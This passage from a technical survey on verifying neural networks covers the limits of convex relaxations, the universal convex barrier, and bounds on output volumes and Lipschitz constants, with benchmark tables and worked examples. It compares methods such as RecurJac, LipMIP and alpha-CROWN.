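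They compared the optimum with a fast linear bound, the dual algorithm of Wong and Kolter, which makes a single backward pass with preset slopes. They also ran PGD and an exact mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit. The table gives upper and lower estimates of the percentage of MNIST test images that a perturbation can make the network misclassify. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Where the exact solver timed out on some images, the true percentage lies between the two numbers shown.

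| Training | ε | PGD | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast linear bound | Overestimate of the best relaxation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For tight bounds | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 | 2.79 |
| For tight bounds | 0.2 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 | 1.17 |
| For tight bounds | 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 | 0.32 |
| For tight bounds | 0.4 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 | 0.45 |
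| Against PGD attacks | 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18 to 5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 | 4.26 to 5.86 |
| Against PGD attacks | 0.05 | 6.06 | 6.11 to 11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 | 11.91 to 17.18 |
| Against PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 | 27.22 to 45.34 |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 | 12.93 to 16.25 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 | 17.03 to 45.27 |
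| Ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37 | 53.37 to 94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 | 3.91 to 44.58 |

The exact answer is known only for the four networks trained for tight bounds, and for three of them the barrier causes little error. At ε = 0.3, the best relaxation overestimated the share of vulnerable images by 0.32 percentage points, while PGD underestimated it by 2.56. Solving the linear programs exactly removed about 95% of the fast bound's error at ε = 0.3, but only 28% at ε = 0.1. However, the networks with small relaxation errors are poor classifiers. The one for ε = 0.3 misclassified 39% of the unperturbed test images.

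The other networks behave very differently. For the network trained against PGD attacks at ε = 0.1, the best relaxation's bound is at least 27 points too high, even if every image the exact solver left undecided is vulnerable. The exact linear programs removed at most about a quarter of the fast bound's error. For the ordinary network at ε = 0.02, looseness in the relaxation accounts for at least 79% of the gap between the best relaxation's bound and the PGD result, so a weak attack cannot explain most of it.

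These figures date from 2019. Faster exact solvers could narrow the ranges in the fourth column, but the column for the best relaxation would stay the same, because it gives the exact optimum of a fixed problem.

A second experiment measured the smallest adversarial distortion for larger networks, which is the radius ε at which misclassified inputs first appear in the box around an image. PGD gives an upper bound on this radius and a relaxation gives a lower bound. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or against attacks, the upper bound was 1.5 to 5 times the best relaxed lower bound. For a small, normally trained convolutional network, the average radius was 0.0527 from PGD, 0.0189 from the best relaxation and 0.0150 from the fast bound. The ratio was larger, about 4.5, for a network with nine hidden layers of 500 neurons trained against attacks.

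Training for tight bounds brought the ratio below 1.5 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, most ratios were between about 1.3 and 2, and this kind of training gave no clear advantage. Networks with random weights also had large gaps, so training isn't their only cause.

This second experiment provides weaker evidence. It used only ten images per dataset, and the search for the best relaxed radius had a tolerance of 5% of the fast bound. It also had no exact radii for comparison, so the factors of 1.5 to 5 are only upper limits on the relaxation's own error.

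### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

Many networks can compute the same function, and their bounds may differ in tightness. If each function had at least one network with exact bounds, training could in principle find it, and the barrier would matter less. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask when such a network exists for continuous piecewise linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. The network must compute the function exactly, and the relaxation must give the exact output range on every input box.

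In the table, "yes" means that every function in the class has a suitable network, and "no" means that at least one function has none.

| Relaxation | Inputs | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | One | Yes | No | No |
| Linear bounds with lower slope fixed at 0 or at 1 | One | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | One | Yes | Yes | Open |
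| Joint relaxation of a whole layer | One | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Triangle | Two or more | No | No | No |

The positive result for interval propagation uses a ramp that rises from 0 to β between two points x₀ and x₁:

β − ReLU(β − β ReLU(x − x₀)/(x₁ − x₀)).

The inner ReLU cuts off values below 0 and the outer one cuts off values above β, so the interval bounds are exact. Adding these ramps can produce any increasing piecewise linear function. The bounds on the sum stay exact because all the ramps reach their lowest values at the left end of the input interval and their highest at the right end. That argument fails for |x|, which falls and then rises. Mirman and colleagues had already proved that no network computing |x| has exact interval bounds.

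For convex functions of one input, the triangle has a further advantage over a single lower line. Such a function can be written as a straight line plus one ReLU for each change of slope, with each ReLU active either to the left or to the right of that change. With k changes of slope, there are 2ᵏ such networks. The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for all of them, whereas fixing the lower slope at 0 gives exact bounds for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations might therefore leave more good networks for training to find, if the harder optimisation problem can be solved.

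With two inputs even the maximum of two numbers fails. The natural network is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

When x and y each range from 0 to 1, x − y ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper edge of the triangle is (x − y + 1)/2. The upper bound is therefore (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. At that point, the relaxed neuron's value is 1/2, while its real value is 0.

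Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network for the maximum avoids the problem. A finite network has finitely many creases, so some small square centred on the line x = y contains no other crease. Within that square, each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on the line. The proof then merges the neurons step by step into a network with a single ReLU of x − y, without ever loosening the triangle bounds. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is the one above. Its upper bound is too high, so the original network's must be too.

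The difficulty comes from the relaxation, since the exact range is easy to find by other means. The maximum never decreases when x or y increases, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its range.

The theorem concerns exact bounds, but approximate ones are possible. An earlier theorem, which Baader and colleagues cite, shows that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any positive tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. The network may be very large, and the theorem doesn't show that training will find it.

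### Relaxing a whole layer, or several layers, together

Mao and colleagues show that relaxing neurons jointly does not, in general, eliminate the loss that comes from relaxing them separately. They study the tightest possible layer-wise relaxation, which at each layer takes the smallest convex region containing every possible combination of that layer's inputs and outputs. Computing this relaxation requires far too much computation for large networks, but no other relaxation that treats layers one at a time can be tighter.

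Their counterexample has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a first hidden layer with the values

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. When both first-layer neurons are on, their values sum to −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. When one is off, the other can be as large as 2. The reachable points (u₁, u₂) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments along the axes, ending at (2, 0) and (0, 2).

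On the triangle, the output is 2 − (u₁ + u₂), which is at least 1. On either spike, one of the absolute values is exactly 1, so the output is again at least 1, and the true minimum is 1.

But the point (1, 1) lies halfway between the tips of the two spikes, so every convex region that contains the reachable points also contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Later layers can't exclude this point, because their constraints don't refer back to the original input and have to be valid for every point passed on to them. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, and it is exactly 0 because the output is a sum of ReLUs, which can't be negative. Interval propagation also gives 0, so on this network the layer-wise relaxation that takes the most computation gives no tighter a lower bound than the one that takes the least.

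The error can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the output weights by T raises the true minimum to T but leaves the bound at 0, and Mao and colleagues prove that such networks exist for any convex polytope of inputs with more than one point. Rescaling also widens the true range, so it doesn't show that the relative error is unlimited, but a separate construction does. This construction maps an input x to the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(1 − x)), which traces a bent line in the plane, and then applies a function that is nearly zero on the line but large inside the bend. The true output hardly varies, but the computed range can be any number of times wider.

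Constraints that span several consecutive layers don't solve the problem either. Mao and colleagues consider a relaxation that covers any fixed fraction of the network's depth short of all of it. Between the first part of the network and the rest, they insert layers that only copy their input, until no group of layers relaxed together spans both parts. The relaxation then again includes points the network can't reach, and its error can be arbitrarily large. Only a relaxation that covers all the layers at once is always exact, and computing it amounts to solving the original problem. The paper therefore replaces the name "single-neuron barrier" with "universal convex barrier". Its results on absolute error extend to sigmoid and tanh networks.

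The proofs of these theorems start with a given relaxation and construct a network on which it fails. They show that no convex relaxation of limited reach is a complete verifier on its own, meaning one that gives exact bounds for every network. They don't give the error on a particular trained network. The constructions use scaled output weights and long runs of copying layers, and nothing in the theorems suggests that training produces these. The large errors on ordinary networks in the MNIST table were measured, as were the small errors on some networks trained for tight bounds.

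### Two ways to recover exactness

Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest layer-wise relaxation becomes exact if one may rewrite the network. Suppose the true output range is [m, n]. Adding a final stage

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

leaves every real output y unchanged, because it only clips values outside [m, n]. The inputs of the two ReLUs always differ by n − m, so their outputs differ by between 0 and n − m. A joint relaxation includes this inequality, which keeps the final bound within [m, n] however loose the earlier layers were. Separate triangles don't include it.

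This is circular as a verification method, because building the final stage requires knowing the exact range. Its theoretical value is in showing that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network that the joint relaxation bounds exactly. This guarantee does not hold for single-neuron relaxations when the functions have two or more inputs.

The maximum of two numbers, written as y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, can be given a tight upper bound without clipping. A relaxation that treats the ReLU together with y includes the constraint ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, which makes the upper bound exactly 1. Methods that group only unstable neurons still give 3/2, because y passes through a neuron that is always on, and the network has only one unstable neuron.

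The second way is to partition the input set. Mao and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation is exact if every piece is a convex polytope and remains one after each layer. The lowest and highest bounds over all pieces then give the exact range. In the counterexample, three pieces suffice to recover the minimum: the inputs where both first-layer neurons are on, those where the first is off, and those where the second is off. Each piece gives a lower bound of 1 because the two spikes are now in different pieces, so the relaxation no longer includes the point between their tips.

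Splitting also makes single-neuron relaxations exact, but it can take many more pieces. Mao and colleagues compare procedures that split the input set by whether a neuron is on or off, and stop splitting a piece only when its bounds are guaranteed to be exact. For single-neuron relaxations, this guarantee requires every neuron to be stable on that piece. In the worst case over splitting orders, the joint relaxation never needs more pieces than the single-neuron one. For a network that computes the maximum of d numbers by repeated comparison, the joint relaxation needs one piece, while the single-neuron relaxation needs 2ᵈ⁻¹, or 512 for ten numbers.

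The count makes the joint relaxation look better than running times on real networks would. A verifier can usually stop once a bound proves the required property, even if the bound is not exact. Each piece also takes much more computation to bound jointly, although for the maximum network the number of constraints grows only in proportion to d.

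## Extra looseness from output boxes and bounded derivatives

Exact limits on every output of a network can still overstate its sensitivity, because they leave out how the outputs vary together. Bounds on derivatives can also be too loose, because they usually leave out which neurons can be on at the same time. Both omissions add to the error at individual neurons, and can matter even when interval propagation finds a network's output range exactly.

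### The volume of an output box

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, measure sensitivity as a volume. As the input moves through its box, the outputs fill a region with flat faces, which is usually not convex. The volume of this region is hard to compute, so they enclose it in a box with one side per output and multiply the lengths of the sides. For m outputs this gives

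V = (max y₁ − min y₁) × ⋯ × (max yₘ − min yₘ).

Finding the smallest such box requires the exact minimum and maximum of every output, which can take hours for a network of a few thousand neurons. Wang and colleagues wanted to penalise the box's volume during training, so they needed a much faster estimate. Their estimate runs on a laptop with a graphics processor but produces a larger box, for two reasons.

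The bound has two sources of looseness. The method uses a linear relaxation of each ReLU, and it evaluates the dual of the relaxed problem only at the point that Wong and Kolter's algorithm supplies, without searching for the best point. The resulting bound is valid, but it can be looser than the optimum of the triangle relaxation.

To check the fast volumes, Wang and colleagues computed the smallest boxes with Reluplex. They used each query to check whether any permitted input produces an output beyond a candidate limit, and adjusted the limit by bisection until it was within a set tolerance of the true one. They compared the two methods on nearly 200 networks, each from a different minimum of the training loss. The fast volume was only slightly too large for most networks, but far too large for a few.

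Errors in the widths multiply when the volume is computed. If each of ten widths is 20% too large, the volume is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times too large. A ten-dimensional volume that is 20% too large corresponds to an average excess of only 1.8% per width. The small differences on most networks are therefore good evidence that the widths were tight, and the large differences may have come from moderate errors in many widths.

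The comparison doesn't measure how much larger the smallest box is than the region inside it. Suppose two outputs are always equal and range from −1 to 1. The reachable outputs form a line segment, which has no area, while the smallest box around it has an area of 4. The fast method and Reluplex could agree exactly on this box. A small volume also doesn't guarantee that every side is narrow, since a box with sides of 0.001 and 100 has an area of only 0.1.

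### Bounding the quantity of interest directly

A classifier's decision depends on differences between its outputs. For the two equal outputs, the separate limits allow a difference from −2 to 2, although the true difference is always 0.

The remedy is to bound the difference between the two outputs directly. If both outputs are the same weighted sum w·h of the last hidden layer, every neuron has the coefficient w − w = 0 in their difference. The neurons cancel before the method replaces any of them with a line, so the direct bound is exactly 0.

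Bounding each output separately can make a proof fail. Suppose y₂ is always y₁ − 0.5, with y₁ between −1 and 1. The first class wins by 0.5 at every input. But y₂ ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the separate bounds only prove that y₁ − y₂ is at least −1.5. Bounding the difference directly gives 0.5, which certifies the label.

The remedy adds almost no computation. With K classes, the final backward pass carries K − 1 rows of coefficients for the margins instead of K rows for the outputs. But it helps only when the outputs share neurons. It makes no difference when two separate neurons compute the terms of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), because their errors don't cancel.

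### The Jacobian and its unknown factors

Derivative bounds start from the chain rule. Inside one flat piece of a ReLU network with n layers of weights, the Jacobian is

J(x) = Wₙ Dₙ₋₁(x) Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ D₁(x) W₁.

Each Dᵢ(x) is a diagonal matrix with one diagonal entry per neuron, 1 if the neuron is on at x and 0 if it is off. When we measure both the input and the output in the l-infinity norm, the size of J is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest size of J over all the flat pieces that overlap the interior of the box.

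A verifier doesn't know in advance which activation patterns occur in the box. As *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) sets out, the pre-activation bounds fix a neuron's factor at 1 if the neuron is certainly on and at 0 if it is certainly off. An unstable neuron contributes an unknown factor, which can be anything in [0, 1]. (The intermediate values cover the kink, where the generalised derivative of ReLU is the whole interval.)

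This makes derivative bounds more fragile than output bounds. A neuron with l = −0.01 and u = 1 adds very little error to the output range, but its derivative factor is known only to lie in [0, 1]. If the neuron is actually always on, and l is negative only because an earlier bound was slightly loose, that small error in l makes the bound on the factor [0, 1] when the factor is always 1.

The assumption that the factors are independent causes a further loss. Consider

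f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, with x between −1 and 1.

Both neurons are unstable, and the derivative is d₁ + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are their factors. Only the first neuron is on for positive x, and only the second is on for negative x, so the slope is 1 everywhere. Treating the factors as independent allows any slope in [0, 2], so the bound on the Lipschitz constant is twice the true value.

Interval propagation bounds this network's output exactly. It gives ReLU(x) the range [0, 1] and −ReLU(−x) the range [−1, 0], which sum to [−1, 1]. The Lipschitz bound of 2 gives only [−2, 2].

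Describing each neuron more precisely on its own wouldn't help, because even the smallest convex region containing all pairs of pre-activation and factor allows any factor from 0 to 1 when the pre-activation is 0. At x = 0 both pre-activations are 0, so both factors can be 1. Only a constraint on the two neurons together, d₁ + d₂ = 1, rules this out.

A verifier can't exclude such combinations without proof, because they can occur. If the second neuron becomes ReLU(0.001 − x), both neurons are on for x between 0 and 0.001, and the true slope there is 2. The Lipschitz constant doubles because of an interval that makes up 0.05% of the input range.

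### Linear relaxation of the Jacobian

Shi and colleagues apply linear bound propagation to the derivative as well as to the network. They extend the network's computation with a backward graph, which evaluates the chain rule from the output towards the input:

Jₙ = Wₙ and Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ Dᵢ Wᵢ.

The last matrix, J₁, is the Jacobian of the whole network, and a final step computes its norm. Multiplication by Wᵢ is linear, so it is exact. The only operations that need a relaxation are multiplying a derivative by an unknown factor and taking absolute values in the norm.

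For the product, let J be one entry of Jᵢ₊₁, with L ≤ J ≤ U, and let d be the factor of the corresponding unstable neuron. If L ≥ 0, the product dJ lies between 0 and J. If U ≤ 0, it lies between J and 0. When J can have either sign, the product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). The upper limit is a ReLU graph with J as its input, and the lower limit is the same graph rotated by half a turn. Shi and colleagues enclose both with chords:

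L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ dJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For example, with L = −1.5 and U = 1.5, the lines allow the product to lie between −0.75 and 0.75 at J = 0, although its true value there is 0. An interval bound would allow −1.5 to 1.5 at every J. The area between the lines is (U − L)²/2, half that of the interval bound.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other lines are as tight. An upper line must be at least 0 at J = L, where d could be 0, and at least U at J = U, where d could be 1. The chord has these values at the two ends, so any other valid line lies above it in between. The same argument applies to the lower line. The product relaxation therefore leaves no slopes to optimise, unlike the lower line under a ReLU, where each slope from 0 to 1 is best for some inputs and none is best for all.

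The norm relaxation also bounds |J| with a chord, from (L, |L|) to (U, |U|). For L = −1 and U = 3, the chord gives |J| ≤ (J + 3)/2. This bound rises from 1 at J = −1 to 3 at J = 3, whereas a constant bound would be 3 throughout.

With these lines, backward substitution starts at the norm and passes through J₁, J₂ and so on to Jₙ, which is the known matrix Wₙ, so the result is a number. The limits L and U at each layer come from further backward passes, much as the pre-activation bounds do.

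Starting the substitution at the norm has the same advantage as bounding output differences directly. For example, max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) has partial derivatives d and 1 − d, where d is the factor of its one ReLU, so their absolute values always add up to 1. Bounding each derivative separately gives [0, 1] for both, which allows a sum of 2, as if the neuron were on for one input and off for the other. Starting at the norm replaces each absolute value with its chord. Here the chords are d and 1 − d, so d cancels and the sum is 1.

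The optimality theorem doesn't make the final bound exact, because it assumes d and J can take any pair of values within their limits. The relaxed product doesn't contain x, which affects the backward graph only through the pre-activation bounds that determine which neurons are unstable. For f(x) = x, even the best lines for each product therefore still give d₁ ≤ 1 and d₂ ≤ 1, so the bound remains 2.

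### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

Two earlier methods use intervals for the derivatives. Fast-Lip, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), uses pre-activation bounds to find the undecided neurons, then bounds the derivatives layer by layer. *RecurJac* (2018) improves on it by recursively computing lower and upper bounds on every entry of the Jacobian in polynomial time. It also handles activations other than ReLU. For leaky ReLU, which has a small slope α on the negative side, the unknown factor lies in [α, 1]. For sigmoid or tanh, the range depends on the pre-activation bounds.

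Shi and colleagues show that RecurJac is a special case of their framework. The two methods give the same Jacobian bounds from the same factor ranges if horizontal lines at L and U replace the sloping ones whenever J can have either sign. With a horizontal line, the bound on the product does not depend on J, so contributions from later layers cannot cancel. RecurJac also uses horizontal lines at most stable neurons, where multiplying by the known derivative of 0 or 1 would be exact.

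Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor of the true constant on every network. Froese and colleagues show that this approximation is NP-hard even for networks with two hidden layers.

### How large the excess is on trained networks

Shi and colleagues first tested their method in 2022 on small classifiers with 16 inputs, where exact solvers sometimes finish. The smallest network with three layers of weights had 32 neurons per hidden layer and an exact Lipschitz constant of 12.13. Their linear bound was 12.28, about 1% too high, and RecurJac's was 12.38. The simplest bound, the product of the layers' norms, was 24.31.

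The next table shows how the bounds change with depth, width and the radius ε. In the last column, the method also splits the problem by whether chosen neurons are on or off, with a limit of 60 seconds. "Unknown" means the exact solver LipMIP did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

| Layers | Width | ε | Exact | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear bound | Linear bound with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
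| 2 | 32 | 0.1 | 15.42 | 29.25 | 15.45 | 16.00 | 15.42 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.1 | 12.32 | 36.99 | 13.95 | 13.24 | 12.36 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.1 | Unknown | 180.87 | 195.16 | 35.64 | 30.32 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.01 | 15.49 | 33.02 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.05 | 15.71 | 33.02 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.1 | Unknown | 33.02 | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.2 | Unknown | 33.02 | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |
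| 3 | 128 | 0.1 | Unknown | 49.39 | 47.23 | 35.66 | 28.69 |

Where the exact value is known, the linear bound exceeds it by at most 7.5%. These are the easiest cases, because the exact solver, LipMIP, finishes only when the network or the radius is small. For the network with three layers and 64 neurons per hidden layer, LipMIP needed 8 seconds at ε = 0.01 and 404 seconds at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1 it ran out of time with an upper bound of 102.64. The linear bound took 6 seconds to compute and was about one-sixth as large.

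RecurJac is slightly tighter than the linear bound in the first row. The optimality theorem compares lines for a single product with the same limits L and U, so it doesn't guarantee which of two programs will give the tighter final bound. At ε = 0.2, the linear bound is higher than the product of norms, even though the latter doesn't use the input box. Both bounds are valid, so a user can compute both and keep the smaller.

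The advantage over RecurJac was larger on image classifiers. Shi and colleagues averaged the bounds over the first 100 MNIST test images for one fully connected and one convolutional network.

| Method | Fully connected: bound | Seconds | Convolutional: bound | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 3,257 | Under 0.01 | 80,240 | Under 0.01 |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 | 12,515 | 115 |
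| LipBaB, stopped early | 948 | 63 | No result | – |
| Linear bound | 688 | 5 | 5,473 | 8 |
| Linear bound with splitting | 397 | 52 | 5,459 | 60 |

On the fully connected network, which had only 40 hidden neurons, splitting reduced the linear bound by 42%. The average true constant is at most 397, so the linear bound was at least 1.7 times too high. On the convolutional network, which had about 9,000 hidden neurons, a minute of splitting reduced the bound by just 0.3%. Across five random initialisations, the average reductions were again about 42% and 0.3%.

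Shi and colleagues also bounded larger convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, without splitting. Their bounds were 4 to 28 times lower than those from RecurJac's relaxation, but still very high. For the deeper CIFAR-10 network, their bound was about 1.05 million, compared with 12.5 million for RecurJac's relaxation and 365 million for the product of norms. If every pixel changed by 0.001, a constant of 1.05 million would allow an output to change by about 1,050.

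No exact value is known for any of these larger networks, so the improvements don't show how much the bounds still overestimate it. A later paper, *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), says Shi and colleagues' method is nearly as tight as mixed-integer programming. The measurements support this only for networks small enough for the exact solver to finish. For the others, the norm of the Jacobian at a few sampled inputs would give a lower bound on the true constant, but Shi and colleagues don't report one.

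The Jacobian bounds can also be used to prove that an output increases with an input, which is true if the lower bound on that derivative is positive. Shi and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income, varying one feature at a time over its whole range and keeping the others fixed. Using the linear method, they proved that the prediction increases with age for 40% of 100 people, compared with 32% using RecurJac. The figures were 98% and 95% for hours worked per week, but only 5% and 0% for capital gains.

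### Impossible activation patterns

Splitting on a neuron replaces its unknown factor with 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Shi and colleagues change only the chosen neuron's pre-activation bounds. This doesn't tighten the bound for f(x) = x. If the first neuron is on, the slope is 1 + d₂, and d₂ can still be anything in [0, 1], so the bound remains 2. If the second neuron is split as well, one of the four resulting cases has both neurons on and a slope of 2, although no input belongs to it.

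The same thing seems to have happened in the experiments. For the three-layer network at ε = 0.05, the method with splitting took less than 14 seconds and gave a bound of 15.82, while the exact constant is 15.71. By the paper's stopping rule, a run that ends before its time limit has no cases left to split, so the remaining 0.7% excess must come from an activation pattern that no input in the box produces. The run on the four-layer network also finished early, with an excess of 0.3%.

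The first neuron is on only when x is positive. If the verifier applied this constraint to the input and recomputed the other pre-activation bounds, it would find that −x is never positive and fix the second neuron as off. Both cases would then have a slope of 1. But recomputing the bounds in every case requires much more work per split.

Exact methods keep track of which inputs belong to each pattern. LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) is a mixed-integer program that, as Luo and colleagues describe it, optimises over the inputs and the ReLU derivatives together, so a pattern counts only if some input produces it. It works for the l1 and l-infinity norms. LipBaB (Bhowmick and colleagues, 2021) splits the input set and handles any p-norm. It found the exact constant of the smallest three-layer network in 3 seconds, compared with 16 for LipMIP. However, its interval bounds on each part of the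 input set are loose, and on the network with 128 neurons per hidden layer its bound was still 73.71 after a minute, more than twice the linear bound.

Both methods accept only ReLU networks. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, extends LipBaB to every network built from continuous piecewise linear functions. These include max-pooling and GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of values and is popular in networks with a restricted Lipschitz constant. One could rewrite such functions as ReLU networks, but the larger network would take much longer to analyse. The algorithm has four steps:

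1. Start with the whole input set and compute an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm. Evaluate the norm at a few random inputs for an initial lower bound.
2. Take the region with the highest upper bound and split it by the state of an undecided neuron. Each part remains a polyhedron of inputs, and impossible patterns drop out because no input satisfies their constraints.
3. Discard any region whose upper bound is below the best lower bound. Where no undecided neuron remains, the network is linear, so a single matrix norm gives the exact value.
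4. Repeat until the upper and lower bounds agree, or until they are within a chosen factor of each other.

On f(x) = x, the only regions with an interior are the negative and the positive inputs, and the slope is 1 on both. The number of regions can grow exponentially with network size, so Splittgerber recommends the method for small models and for checking faster bounds. Stopping the method early still gives valid upper and lower bounds on the constant.

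*MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) connects the factors to the input with an algebraic constraint. For a neuron with pre-activation z and a factor d of 0 or 1, it requires

(d − 1/2)z ≥ 0.

This makes d equal to 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, but leaves it free when z = 0. On f(x) = x, both pre-activations are zero at x = 0, so both factors can be 1 and the upper bound is again 2. If the second neuron becomes ReLU(−x − 0.001), the kinks no longer coincide and the bound falls to the true constant of 1, whereas treating the factors as independent would still give 2. The paper also computes a lower bound from activation patterns that occur on actual regions of inputs. This bound is 1 for f(x) = x, so the two bounds would place the true constant between 1 and 2.

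### Jacobian bounds since 2025

Recent work on Jacobian bounds has come largely from control engineering, where proving that a system is stable often requires bounding a derivative over a whole region of states. Li and colleagues describe how the α,β-CROWN tool now bounds derivatives in the same way as outputs, by adding a gradient node for each operation in the network and applying its ordinary linear relaxations to the extended graph.

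*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) uses the simpler interval approach. It computes pre-activation bounds by interval propagation, turns them into ranges for the activation derivatives, and multiplies these by the weight matrices layer by layer. The resulting limits replace a condition on infinitely many states with an eigenvalue calculation for one constant matrix. To reduce the looseness, the method divides the state set into smaller parts and bounds each separately.

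The unknown factor need not be independent of the input when the activation is smooth. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) bounds each activation derivative by linear functions of the pre-activation. The products of derivatives then need a relaxation of their own, for which the paper uses McCormick inequalities. If p is at least p₁ and q is at least q₁, then (p − p₁)(q − q₁) ≥ 0, which gives the linear bound

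pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁.

Three similar inequalities cover the other combinations of limits. Shi and colleagues' upper chord is a weighted average of two of the four, with weights that make d cancel. When d has a linear bound that follows the pre-activation closely, keeping d can preserve some of the dependence on the input. This helps more with tanh or sigmoid, whose derivatives change gradually, than with ReLU, whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1.

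Relaxing a derivative in several steps can also add error. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x), so a general-purpose tool can relax tanh first and then the square. Instead, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) encloses the whole bell-shaped derivative between two lines, often tangents to the curve, and does the same for the derivative of sigmoid.

Some applications need the average of the derivative over a region rather than its maximum. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) bounds integrals of a network's values and derivatives, which is useful for networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. The method computes interval bounds on small parts of the domain, adds up their contributions, and subdivides the domain adaptively. Loose bounds matter less for an integral than for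 a maximum, because a part that covers one thousandth of the domain contributes only its share to the integral, while a loose bound on that part alone can set the bound on the maximum.

### Converting between norms

A bound can also become looser when it is computed for one norm and converted to another. LipSDP, a semidefinite method, bounds the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distances. To compare it with their l-infinity results, Shi and colleagues multiplied its bounds by √d, where d is now the number of inputs. The factor is necessary because a change of at most ε in each of d inputs can have a Euclidean length of √d ε. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, the factor is 28.

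For a single output with gradient g, the l-infinity constant is the largest value of ‖g‖₁, and the Euclidean constant is the largest value of ‖g‖₂. The ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is always between 1 and √d, which is 28 here. Multiplying a Euclidean bound by 28 is exact if all the entries of g have the same absolute value, but makes the bound 28 times too high if the output depends on only one pixel. For a gradient with independent Gaussian entries, ‖g‖₁ is typically about 22 times ‖g‖₂, so multiplying by 28 overestimates it by only about 25%.

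In the tests with 16 inputs, the factor was 4. LipSDP's converted bound for the smallest three-layer network was 21.49, against an exact value of 12.13, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the excess came from the conversion. Shi and colleagues therefore present the converted figures for reference only. They also warn that their method may become much looser for Euclidean distances, because bounding neurons one at a time fits the l-infinity norm better.

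Even two bounds for the same norm can measure different things. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, bounded Euclidean constants for AlexNet and VGG-16, image classifiers much larger than any that Shi and colleagues tested. Their definition compares each input in the region with the fixed centre x₀, whereas the usual one compares every pair of inputs, so their constant can be smaller. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is −1 at the centre and at most 1 elsewhere, its output changes from the centre by at most half as much as its pre-activation does. Between two inputs where the pre-activation is positive, the output changes by the same amount as the pre-activation. The constant from the centre limits how far the output can move from f(x₀), but not the slope between two other points in the region.

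## Choosing better lines at little cost

The line under an unstable ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1. Fixed rules such as DeepPoly's set each slope using only the neuron's own interval. A verifier can instead adjust the slopes to tighten the output bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best one it has found.

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method now called α-CROWN, which adjusts all the slopes together by gradient steps. LeCates and Wu note that the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions were both built on it.

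### Tuning one slope

For the tent network y = x + 1 − 2 ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], linear propagation gives y ≤ 1 + (1 − 2α)x. The largest value of this bound over the interval is

1 + |1 − 2α|,

which is 2 at slopes 0 and 1, and 1 at slope 1/2. The lower bound of 0 uses only the chord, so it doesn't depend on α. Slope 1/2 therefore gives the exact range [0, 1].

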